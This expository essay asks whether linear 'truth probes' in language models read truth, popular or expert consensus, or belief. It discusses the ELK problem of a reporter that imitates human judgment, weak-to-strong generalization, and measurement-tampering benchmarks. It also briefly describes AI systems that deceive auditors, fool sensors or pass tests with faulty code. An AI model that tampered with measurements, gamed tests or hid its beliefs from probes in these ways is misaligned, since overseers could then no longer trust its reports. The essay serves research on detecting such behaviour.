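# Do language models represent what is true or what people would say?

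## What a truth probe is and what it might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Such probes do very well on simple sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). In the larger models they studied, the same probes sorted true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy.

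A probe's success at separating true sentences from false ones is hard to interpret because the two differ in several ways at once. Most people accept true sentences, experts endorse them, and the people who write them down usually believe them. A probe that detected any one of these properties would sort the sentences in the same way.

### From text to activations

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token in a text is. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Models learn this next-token prediction in pretraining, when engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Engineers don't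 label which sentences are true at this stage. The text includes both physics textbooks and horoscopes, and the model is trained to predict both. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even when the prompt asked for accurate answers.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, human raters' preferences, and tasks where a computer can check the answer.

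Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new list for each token from the previous layer's lists for that token and those before it. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one token, and in most models it has thousands of entries. Because an activation can't reflect later tokens, only those at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why truth probes usually take their input from the final token.

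### From activations to a score

To build a probe, researchers collect statements, label each one true or false, run them through the model and save one activation per statement. They then look for a set of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

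Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights and σ is the logistic function. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, a large positive total gives a score near 1, and a large negative total gives a score near 0. The probe is called linear because it only weighs and adds.

Researchers usually find the weights with logistic regression, which adjusts them step by step until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, trains its probes this way on 70% of each set of statements and tests them on the other 30%. Marks and Tegmark also used a method that needs no step-by-step adjustment. They subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and used the result as the weights.

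Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Researchers first subtract the overall average from every activation, which centres the data on zero. If the true statements then average (1, −0.5) and the false ones (−1, 0.5), the difference gives the weights (2, −1). A new statement with the activation (0.6, 0.2) gets the total 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe rates the statement as more likely true than false. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) applies this procedure to real models, computing its weights from the averages of only fifty labelled examples.

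Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe divides that space with a flat boundary, and its weights form an arrow at right angles to the boundary. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which true and false statements separate. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed with a toy model that next-token prediction alone can produce such a direction if true statements in the training text tend to appear alongside other true statements.

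Bao and colleagues checked whether a probe could separate true statements from false ones even if the model had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with random ones, fitted four types of probe to statements about animals, and measured how often a true statement outscored a false one. The results were between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0. So training had put something into the model that correlates with truth on these statements. The experiment doesn't show what that something is, so calling it a "truth direction" is somewhat premature.

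### Five readings of one score

The claim "People use only a tenth of their brains" is false. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part of it impairs some ability. Many people still believe the claim, but the share varies between groups. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) found that 36% of the general public, 33% of educators and 14% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses agreed with the sentence "We only use 10% of our brain" in an online survey of American volunteers. By contrast, *What Does the General Public Know (or Not) About Neuroscience?* (Arévalo, Simoes and colleagues, 2022) found that only 45% of 1,128 volunteers in Brazil rejected a similar sentence. Neither sample is representative of its country, and the American one excluded people without at least some college, but education alone does not explain the gap.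 According to *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*, an earlier Brazilian survey found that 59% of participants with college degrees believed the claim.

Consensus here means what most people in a stated group would say is true. For popular consensus the group is a general public, and for expert consensus it is the people who study the subject. For example, a Brazilian public and the world's neuroscientists disagree about whether people use only a tenth of their brains.

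Assertability is closely related to consensus. A claim is assertable if speakers would accept it as proper to make, whether or not it is true. The number of grains of sand on a beach is either odd or even, so one of those two claims is true, but nobody could properly assert either. A motivational speaker may say that people use only a tenth of their brains without anyone in the room objecting, so that claim is assertable there even though it is false. People who agree on a claim will mostly also accept each other making it, so most tests would not distinguish a probe that reads assertability from one that reads consensus.

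A probe might also be reading one of two kinds of belief. Speaker-relative belief is what the model represents the author or character of a text as believing. Model-relative belief is what the model itself takes to be true, whoever is speaking. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied the difference by having models play historical figures. One of their test statements, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, is false, but Darwin would probably have accepted it. To play Darwin well, a model has to keep track of what he thought, but its own view of light may not change. Probes can mix up the two kinds of belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the sentences before a statement often shifted its probe score even when they should not have affected its truth.

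The table lists what a high score on the claim about brains could mean, and how an ideal probe of each kind would score that claim and a plain fact.

| What the probe reads | What a high score on "People use only a tenth of their brains" means | Score for that claim | Score for "Paris is the capital of France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | It is true | Low | High |
| Popular consensus | Most people in a stated group would say it | High for the Brazilian volunteers, low for the American ones | High |
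| Expert consensus | Neuroscientists would say it | Low | High |
| Speaker-relative belief | This speaker believes it | Depends on the speaker | High for any ordinary speaker |
| Model-relative belief | The model itself takes it to be so | Unknown in advance | High for any competent model |

All five probes give the same answer about Paris. Each property in the table is a truth-like feature, meaning an internal feature that behaves like truth on ordinary statements, so no number of ordinary statements will tell them apart. Adding a few statements on which they differ barely helps if one looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 980 statements like the one about Paris and 20 that a given public gets wrong. A probe that reads only that public's opinion will score 98%, and most people would attribute the missing 2% to noise.

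To tell apart two candidates for what a probe reads, it helps to look separately at the statements on which they disagree. Marks and Tegmark did this to check whether their probes merely registered how probable a piece of text was, since true sentences are often more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model they tested gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated sentences about cities, probability and truth were negatively correlated (−0.63), and probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this sort. Probability alone therefore cannot explain the truth probes' results.

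They had no such test for human opinion, as they acknowledged. They used simple, uncontroversial statements and did not try to separate what is true from what is widely believed or what educated people believe. Material for such a test exists, for instance in the TruthfulQA benchmark, a set of questions that many people get wrong. Yet three years later, Sturgeon and colleagues still fitted their probes to 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, and a probe fitted that way starts out with much the same ambiguity.

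A low score on the claim about brains would count against the view that the probe reads the opinion of people like the Brazilian volunteers. But we couldn't tell from that score whether the probe reads truth or expert consensus, because the experts are right about the claim.

The labels pose a further problem for anyone trying to measure what the model itself believes. People assign them based on what people know, which, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, may differ from what the model has learned. If a model believes the claim about brains, a perfect probe of the model's beliefs will give that claim a high score, which will be counted as an error because the claim is labeled false. Middling scores are also hard to interpret, since a 0.5 may mean that the model is undecided or only that the probe failed to detect its view.

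### Who needs the answer

Many auditors would like a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition on which lying is making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. Evans and colleagues similarly distinguished a truthful system, whose statements match the world, from an honest one, whose statements match its beliefs. An auditor who knows the facts can check truthfulness from the model's statements alone. Checking honesty requires some access to what the model believes, and a probe that reads popular consensus instead would mislead the auditor. Suppose a model sells brain-training courses by telling customers that they use only a tenth of their brains, while representing that claim as false. If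 most people believed the claim, the probe would pass the lie and flag a model that honestly contradicted its customers.

No consensus exists on the statements that matter most to auditors. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, with at least 95% probability, that a certain model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support claims this strong. A probe that had learned to read public opinion could not be used to assess such a claim, however accurate it was on capitals and Spanish nouns, because the public has no opinion about a particular model's hidden goals.

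Philosophers ask whether the same probes show that language models have beliefs at all. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what the probes and certain behavioural tests reveal. This is in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a believer where that helps to predict what it does. They also grant that their probes may track something else, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. This matters to the philosophical question because a system could represent what other people think very accurately without having any opinions of its own. If the probes detect only consensus or the views of speakers, they are evidence that the model represents other people's opinions, not that it has its own.

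Finding out which of the five candidates a probe reads takes several steps. The first is to decide, before seeing any results, what would make a feature represent truth rather than agreement, since otherwise almost any result will pass for a success. The model's training then gives some indication of which features it is likely to have formed. This guides the choice of statements, which must include cases where the plausible candidates disagree. Fitting the probe is worthwhile only once the data include such cases, and the probe must then be tested on statements, speakers and lies unlike those it was trained on.

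## Why labels written by people cannot separate an honest reporter from an imitator

People can reliably label a probe's training statements only when they can check the facts, but auditors want probes for statements that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes how training on checkable statements can go wrong even if every label is correct. Researchers now call this problem ELK, after the report's title.

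### The vault and its two reporters

In their example, an AI system operates the sensors and machinery in a vault that holds a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show next. The system tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

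Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, so people can only judge them by the video. Suppose one sequence lets a thief hang a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the screen and the theft, so it probably contains the information the owners need.

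To extract that information, the owners add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter. The owners train the reporter on clips that people understand well and hope it will also answer honestly about clips they don't.

Christiano and colleagues test this plan on an idealized case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with probabilities attached and arrows showing which variables depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human network has more familiar variables, such as where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in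 the robber's pack". Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a training method that fails in this simple case would work on them.

One possible reporter is the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents about the world. It finds the diamond's location and checks whether that location is inside the vault. Another is the human simulator, which answers as a person with limited evidence would. It takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what someone who saw them would conclude.

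Suppose people label 10,000 clips without being fooled by any trick. The diamond stays in place in 6,000 of the clips, and someone visibly takes it in the other 4,000.

| Clips | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 in which it stays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 with a visible theft | No | No | No | No |
| The first with a hidden theft | No | Yes | No | Yes |

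If each answer that differs from the label adds one point to the loss, both reporters finish the 10,000 clips with a loss of zero. Training works by lowering the loss, so the labels do not make training more likely to produce one reporter than the other, and a million more clips of the same kind would not change that. The reporters give different answers only on clip 10,001, where the thief uses the screen. If that clip gets into the training set, its label will be wrong, and the direct translator's correct answer will add a point to its loss.

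Christiano and colleagues think people can keep such errors rare enough. If 10,000 clips were enough to train the direct translator, for instance, they would tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and rechecking any label with an unusually large effect on the reporter. They worry more that the direct translator and the imitator would tie even if every label were correct.

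A truth probe that acts as a direct translator reads model-relative belief, and one that acts as a human simulator reads something close to consensus. Even a simple linear probe could act as a human simulator, because a model trained on human writing may already compute what people would say about a statement. The probe would then only have to find the direction in which the model stores the result. The ELK report discusses this kind of reuse in an appendix, but its main argument assumes the harder task of building a simulation of people from scratch.

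### Remedies and their counterexamples

Better labels can rule out some imitators but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the clip. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A typical viewer may not think of number 9, so a reporter that simulates typical viewers will get some of these clips wrong. But a reporter that simulates a viewer thorough enough to check all 100 will match every label and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Teaching people more physics with the help of AI would let them label more kinds of attack correctly, but the same problem would remain for attacks they still don't understand, unless it is practical for people to learn everything the predictor has learned.

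"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore turns to penalties that depend on how a reporter works and not only on its answers. It frames the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where that method produces the human simulator. One such case is enough to reject a method, so the counterexamples below show how a method could fail but give little evidence of how likely that failure is.

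A penalty on complexity favours a direct translator over a human simulator only if the translator is simpler. The translator needs just a kind of dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that model has a fixed size, and the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People who lived in such a world and saw only how many cells were on in each large block would think in terms of objects that drift and collide. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so the penalty can favour the simulator once the objects are large enough.

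Penalizing computation time might work better. The simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage disappears if the training clips require only easy reasoning. The time needed to simulate a person then stays the same as the predictor grows, while a translator may have to search through, say, 10¹³ variables. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach than about a complexity penalty, because cleverly chosen clips might make simulating a person slow enough for the penalty to work.

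"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that use late stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera shows. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then determine that people will see nothing wrong before it determines whether the theft happens. So when a probe finds a feature in an early layer, its location is weak evidence that the feature isn't about human opinion.

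Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across clips. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, except that in one the screen later rips. A human simulator will report only the theft with the ripped screen, which should make people suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could work out which checks people can apply and give answers that pass them. The effort this takes depends mostly on the people, so it need not grow as the predictor grows. The authors call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may still give the direct translator a large advantage.

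Early the next year the center invited proposals from the public. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If the same video can come from a safe diamond or a hacked camera, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would put the chance of a theft at 10%. The reporter can answer "stolen" for a tenth of the predictor's possible states, chosen without regard to whether they involve a theft. Its answers then vary with the internal state but carry no information about the diamond.

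Other entrants wanted to reward reporters for answers that help a second AI system with a task. A reporter could then hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. In the original report, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### The trouble with cheap interpretations

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. From a logician's point of view, the problem is that such mappings are too easy to find.

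In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which pairs its words with things in some domain. Any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation and usually under many. Here the sentences are the labellers' answers, the domain is the predictor's network, and the reporter supplies the interpretation. Any interpretation that makes the answers true satisfies the training objective. The word "diamond" might be paired with whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds, or with an unrelated quantity that happened to be high in the right clips. In the second case, the reporter's answers may accurately describe the network under its own interpretation and still give the owners no information about the diamond. Where the labellers were fooled, the intended interpretation makes their answer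 false, so an unintended one that makes it true gets a lower loss.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations of 1,000 statements. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and none is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will fit any labels, even ones assigned by tossing a coin. Testing the probe on new statements will show that such labels were random, because they contain no pattern that could carry over. But it won't show that a probe has learned what people say rather than what is true, because new statements labelled by the same people follow the same pattern.

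The labels could come from people who study the network's internal workings instead of people who watch the vault. Training would then have to account for what the parts of the network do. But the reporter would still copy these experts' systematic mistakes, and the method requires experts who understand large networks much better than anyone did when the ELK report appeared.

### Experiments that imitate the problem

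Nobody can test directly how a model behaves when its knowledge exceeds that of all its human teachers, because nobody could mark the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human teacher with a small language model. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

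performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A perfect imitator of the teacher would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, GPT-4, the student recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap across 22 language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers human raters preferred.

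So the students did better than their teachers, but they also copied some of their teachers' errors. With ordinary training, a student's rate of agreement with its teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if the student reproduced some of the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theoretical error bounds, which depend on the quality of the teacher and imply that the student should not train too long on the teacher's labels.

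Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than with human teachers. This is because training on human text rewards a model for predicting human errors, whereas GPT-4's training did little to reward predicting the errors of a much smaller model.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a setup closer to the vault example. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened, but can all be wrong at once. In one dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the measurements check its contents for shine, hardness and the printed word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and overwrite the other two checks. The training data held 5,000 trusted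 programs, whose measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was there when it was gone. Researchers had to distinguish these programs from ones where the diamond was really there, without seeing correct labels for any untrusted program.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on this dataset. Results were weaker on a set of stories about AI systems that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceive the auditor instead. A classifier trained on the correct labels separated real from fake successes almost perfectly, so the stories contained enough information to tell them apart, but no method without those labels came close. The best of these was a probe trained to recognize cases where the measurements contradicted one another. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance,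 tending to score fake successes above real ones. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to spot faulty functions that pass all their tests, no method improved much on the baselines. One such function is meant to add two numbers but doubles the first, and it passes because the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tried telling the model how good each piece of feedback was by including a description of the evaluator in every training example. After training, they gave the model a description of a better evaluator than any it had met. Entrants for the ELK prize had proposed something similar. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model trained this way may learn only how the feedback varied with the description, and may behave badly on descriptions absent from training.

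In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for "unbiased" writing. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. The labels therefore undid part of the damage from the biased data. Because Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and a closely related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training articles, Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

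The second experiment by Harris and colleagues used questions with clear right answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The model was also given a label showing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to 0%, a value they had held out. The rate of wrongly accepted answers was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. These are averages over nine training runs that differed only in random seed. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained as agreeable as the original model.

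The reward scheme makes this problem easier than the vault. If the values of s were spread evenly, a model that accepted everything would, without labels, earn as much reward on average as a truthful one, much like the tie between the two reporters. The labels broke the tie because, whenever s was below 1, they marked cases in which telling the truth earned more reward than agreeing. The vault's owners can't provide such cases, because they can't reward a reporter for contradicting them about a theft they failed to notice.

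## What would make a feature represent the truth and not the agreement about it

When truth and consensus agree on every labelled statement, the labels can't show which of them a feature represents. It may help to ask what the feature depends on. According to causal theories of content in philosophy, a thought is about dogs because of the way dogs cause it. Similarly, a feature in a language model might represent truth if the facts themselves control it in the right way.

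### What a state indicates

Causal theories start from cases like tree rings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died, provided the weather was normal. The rings indicate the age because they depend on it, whether or not anyone counts them. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of thought on this relation. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, give its core as a condition on probabilities. A state B can have the content X only if

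Pr(X | B) = 1 > Pr(X)

In words, X is certain given the state and was not certain without it.

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, describes a car that can travel at any of 100 speeds. Its speedometer shows the exact speed, and a device connected to the speedometer sounds one of four tones to tell a new driver when to change gear. The third tone, for example, sounds at any speed from 25 to 49 mph. A tone carries less information than the speedometer reading (2 bits against 6.65), but it groups speeds that call for the same gear. A truth feature would similarly discard a sentence's wording and subject and keep a single distinction, which could be true versus false or accepted versus rejected.

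Beliefs can be false, but indication alone leaves no room for error, since smoke indicates a fire only if there is a fire. Dretske's later account, as Stich summarises it, uses learning to explain how error is possible. At first, a state in an animal's brain only indicates something. Conditioning then gives the state control over a movement because of what it indicates. Indicating that thing becomes the state's function, which it can fail to perform. Training might give a model's feature a function in the same way, but whether truth would then be the standard of correctness depends on what the training rewards.

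### The chain from fact to feature

A state usually indicates more than one thing. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina at the back of the eye, and the pattern triggers a state in the brain. The state indicates the dog, but it also indicates the retinal pattern. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about the distant dog and not about a nearer link in the chain. For a language model, the chain looks like this:

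fact → human opinion → text → feature

People find out that Paris is the capital of France and write it down. Training on their text adjusts the model's weights, and the weights later give the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" a high value on the feature. Unlike the dog, the fact has its effect during training, perhaps years before anyone shows the model the sentence.

On several causal theories, a state's content is whichever cause makes the state most probable. Roche and Sober prove that such theories favour the nearer cause whenever it screens off the farther one, meaning that once we know about the nearer cause, the farther one makes no difference to the probability of the state. Let T stand for a claim's being true, C for people's accepting it and F for a high value on the feature. If C screens off T from F, then

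Pr(F | T) − Pr(F) = [Pr(C | T) − Pr(C)] × [Pr(F | C) − Pr(F)] / [1 − Pr(C)]

Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that people accept 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Suppose also that the feature is high on 96% of accepted claims and 4% of rejected ones. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.368, so the feature is high on 86.8% of true claims. It fits opinion better than truth, but so would any imperfectly reliable feature at the end of a chain that runs from truth to opinion to text. The text is closer to the feature than opinion is, so anyone who rules out truth because opinion is closer would also have to rule out opinion.

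On another theory, the content is whichever cause is most probable given the state. This can select the farther cause, but "true or widely believed" is always at least as probable as "true", so the theory selects the looser content. A feature with that content would count as correct even when it responds to a popular myth. Roche and Sober examined seven basic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none solved both problems. A variant that squares the probabilities did, but it failed once they made the second problem slightly harder. They still think the approach is worth pursuing. There is not yet an accepted formula for working out what a feature represents from the correlations between the feature, the facts and people's opinions.

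### A test for information beyond consensus

Probabilities can answer a narrower question, which is whether the feature carries any information about truth that the consensus lacks. Now let T record whether a claim is true or false, C the consensus about it and F the feature's value. The feature carries information about truth beyond consensus only if

I(F; T | C) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much learning F reduces uncertainty about T on average when C is already known. If it is zero, someone who knows the consensus learns nothing more about the truth from the feature.

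The table shows two features on 1,000 invented claims, 900 of which the public judges correctly.

| Claims | Number | First feature high on | Second feature high on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and true | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Accepted but false | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Rejected but true | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Rejected and false | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The first feature matches the truth on 90% of the claims, but its conditional information is zero. Someone who knows that the public accepts a claim learns nothing more from the feature about whether it is true, because the feature is high on all accepted claims. The second feature matches the truth on 95% of the claims and removes about 0.19 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that consensus leaves.

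A positive result depends on whose consensus C measures. A feature that tracks expert consensus will pass the test if C measures popular consensus. C must also be precise enough. Suppose the feature tracks the share of people who accept a claim, but C records only whether a majority does. Claims that 99% of people accept are probably true more often than claims that 51% accept, so the feature will pass even though it tracks only opinion. In small samples, the estimate also tends to be above zero by chance. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the truth labels among claims with the same consensus and seeing how large the estimate still is.

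Even a reliable finding that a feature doesn't vary with the truth once agreement is held fixed leaves open what the feature represents. When someone sees a dog, their brain state similarly depends on the dog only through the pattern on their retina, yet few people conclude that we see only our own retinas.

### Ulcers before 1980

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them mainly on acid and stress. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found evidence that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most of them. A researcher could give the sentence "Most peptic ulcers come from a bacterial infection" to a model trained only on text from before 1980.

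The model would have to actually be trained on old text, because telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. Its developers avoided modern AI tools for transcribing scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents (*Time Machine Experiments*). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured the probabilities that various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while those from the modern Llama-3.1-8B stayed comparatively flat across the whole period.

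A feature in the pre-1980 model could reflect what doctors of the time wrote about ulcers and how far they agreed, but not Warren and Marshall's results or the change of opinion that followed. If the feature tracks only medical opinion, it will be low for the claim that bacteria cause ulcers. It would probably have been just as low if stress really had been the main cause, since the textbooks would have been much the same.

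But the bacteria were causing ulcers long before 1980, so they may have left traces in the records. Pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs, and some ulcer patients may have recovered after taking antibiotics for something else. Such records open a second path:

fact → recorded observations → text → feature

This path restores a link to the fact only if a different cause of ulcers would have led to different observations. The training text must also contain enough of these observations, and the model must combine them into a conclusion that affects the feature. A model that can work out the answer when asked to reason about the records might still have a feature that follows the textbooks. Opinion can also distort the records. Doctors who thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria had little reason to look for them and could dismiss any they saw as contamination.

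The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, the pre-1931 model, predicts that a second world war is unlikely. This is weaker evidence that the model relies on opinion than it may seem, because the war had not yet happened and could not have left traces, although some of its causes had. Roche and Sober note that causal theories exclude propositions about the future as contents for this reason. The ulcer claim is a better test because it was already true when people wrote the training text.

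Researchers disagree about how far a model could get from such traces. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses the idea that, with enough data and computing power, a capable model could in principle reconstruct the hypotheses that scientists have discovered. Its main example is Max Planck's work of 1900. Classical physics implied that a hot body would emit infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, which had no place in classical mechanics. The paper also describes Zahavy's argument that Einstein did not reach general relativity by compressing data, because Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when he began. The ulcer hypothesis requires less invention. Doctors already knew that bacteria cause many diseases, so the model would only have to apply that idea to an unexpected organ. It would still be choosing the best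 explanation of patchy evidence, and a careful reasoner might have given the hypothesis only a moderate probability.

### Whether a chain through testimony stops there

A feature that depends on the facts only through testimony might still represent the facts. Someone who has never been to Paris can think about the city itself and not just about what people say about it. Similarly, sight works through the retina but represents the dog in front of us. These examples show that a representation need not be about the intermediate links it depends on. Whether the same is true of a model's feature depends on what makes sight represent the dog and not the image on the retina.

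Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends an answer that Dretske gave in 1986. If a creature has only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium with an internal magnet, nothing determines whether its internal state represents the distant object or the nearer signal. But a kangaroo rat can either see or hear a rattlesnake, and both the image and the sound trigger the same state. The state therefore isn't specifically about either signal, and the snake is what they have in common. Having two signals doesn't rule out that the state is about "snake image or snake sound", but if the rat can learn new signs, such as a smell, no fixed list of signals can specify what the state is about.

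A language model also has many routes to a claim. Its training text may include the claim in encyclopedias, exam answers and news reports, in many wordings and several languages. By Dretske's reasoning, this counts against saying that the feature represents a particular piece of text. But an encyclopedia entry and an exam answer usually have a common source nearer than the fact, which is the opinion their writers share. The image and the sound of the snake have no common source nearer than the snake itself. If all the model's routes to a claim pass through people's opinion of it, Dretske's argument supports saying only that the feature represents what people agree on.

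The reply therefore works better where some routes, such as recorded measurements and calculation, bypass opinion. Few people have considered whether 4,817 × 3,209 is greater than 15 million, but a model may be able to work it out. For the ulcer claim, an experimenter could show the pre-1980 model a set of biopsy reports that find bacteria in most ulcer patients and in few other people. If the feature's activation rose while the model still predicted that doctors of the time would reject the claim, the feature would not represent the doctors' consensus. It might still represent what a person who had seen the reports would conclude, so this test would not rule out the human simulator.

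Garson also describes a rule from the philosopher Karen Neander that would favour truth more directly. If a nearer link carries information about a farther one, but not the reverse, the farther one is what is represented. Opinion often carries information about the facts, so under this rule a feature that follows opinion could represent truth, except on subjects where opinion is no better than chance. The rule may also count too many things as content. The philosopher Peter Schulte imagines toads that hunt insects which turn red after eating potassium. Because redness carries information about potassium, the rule implies that the toad's visual state could represent potassium, which Neander's own view of perception excludes.

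### Four conditions for a belief

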